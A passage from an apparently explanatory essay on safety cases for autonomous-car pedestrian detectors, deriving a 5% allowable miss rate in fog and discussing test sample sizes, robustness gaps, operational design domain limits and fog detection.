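- if the camera's detector fails to find the pedestrian by the stopping distance, the lidar, the planner or the pedestrian prevents a collision 98% of the time.

Then

allowed miss rate = accepted collisions per km / (encounters per km × share of misses that end in a collision)

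= 0.0000001 / (0.0001 × 0.02) = 5%

The detector must therefore find at least 95% of pedestrians in fog by the stopping distance. The largest acceptable gap depends on how well it does in clear weather. If it misses 2% of pedestrians there, the gap can be at most 3 points, but if it misses 4.5%, the gap can be at most half a point. A detector that misses 10% in both conditions fails the requirement even though its gap is zero.

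The 98% is probably the weakest assumption, since fog may affect the lidar too. If nothing else could prevent a collision, the allowed miss rate would be 0.1%.

The pass mark also determines how much testing the developer needs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs a detector that finds all the pedestrians in 59 independent encounters. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The ACDC fog images used by Mahin and colleagues contain 238 people, many of whom presumably appear in the same scenes, so the images could support the 5% claim at best.

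### Using the gap to limit where a car drives

Even when the pass mark applies to performance in fog, the robustness gap can help a developer decide what to do about a failure. Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in fog when the limit is 5%. The right response depends on how it performs in clear weather. If it misses 2% there, the developer can exclude fog from the operational design domain and keep the detector. If it misses 11%, excluding fog would barely help, and the developer needs a better detector.

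This use of the gap depends on a fair clean baseline. If the clear images come from easier streets than the foggy ones, the developer could prohibit operation in fog and find that the detector still fails on the harder streets in sunshine.

Measuring the gap at several severities can also suggest which conditions to permit. If the same detector misses 4% of pedestrians in light fog and 12% in dense fog, the developer might permit only light fog. This limit again comes from the 5% pass mark, because gaps of 2 and 10 points alone do not show which level of fog is acceptable.

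A common and correct objection is that a gap sets no minimum performance, so a detector that is equally bad in every condition looks fine. A sensible safety case therefore requires a pass mark in every condition and uses the gap only for diagnosis.

A harder objection is that a gap covers only the shifts somebody thought to test. The same is true of the shifted score, and ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios as a separate task from known ones, with further monitoring once the cars are on the road. But a small gap in fog, rain and snow can easily make people overconfident about how the model will handle an ambulance parked in front of a sign, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Adding one more factor with three levels to the 972 scenarios of Vassilev and colleagues would have made 2,916. The developer therefore has to argue that the tested conditions represent the whole operational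 design domain, because the gap is no evidence that they do.

A limit on use also works only if the car or its operator can tell when conditions are outside it. Fog can form during a journey, and the camera-based weather estimators tried in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* could not reliably identify it. A developer who excludes fog because of a large robustness gap must therefore show that the car will recognise fog in time to slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.
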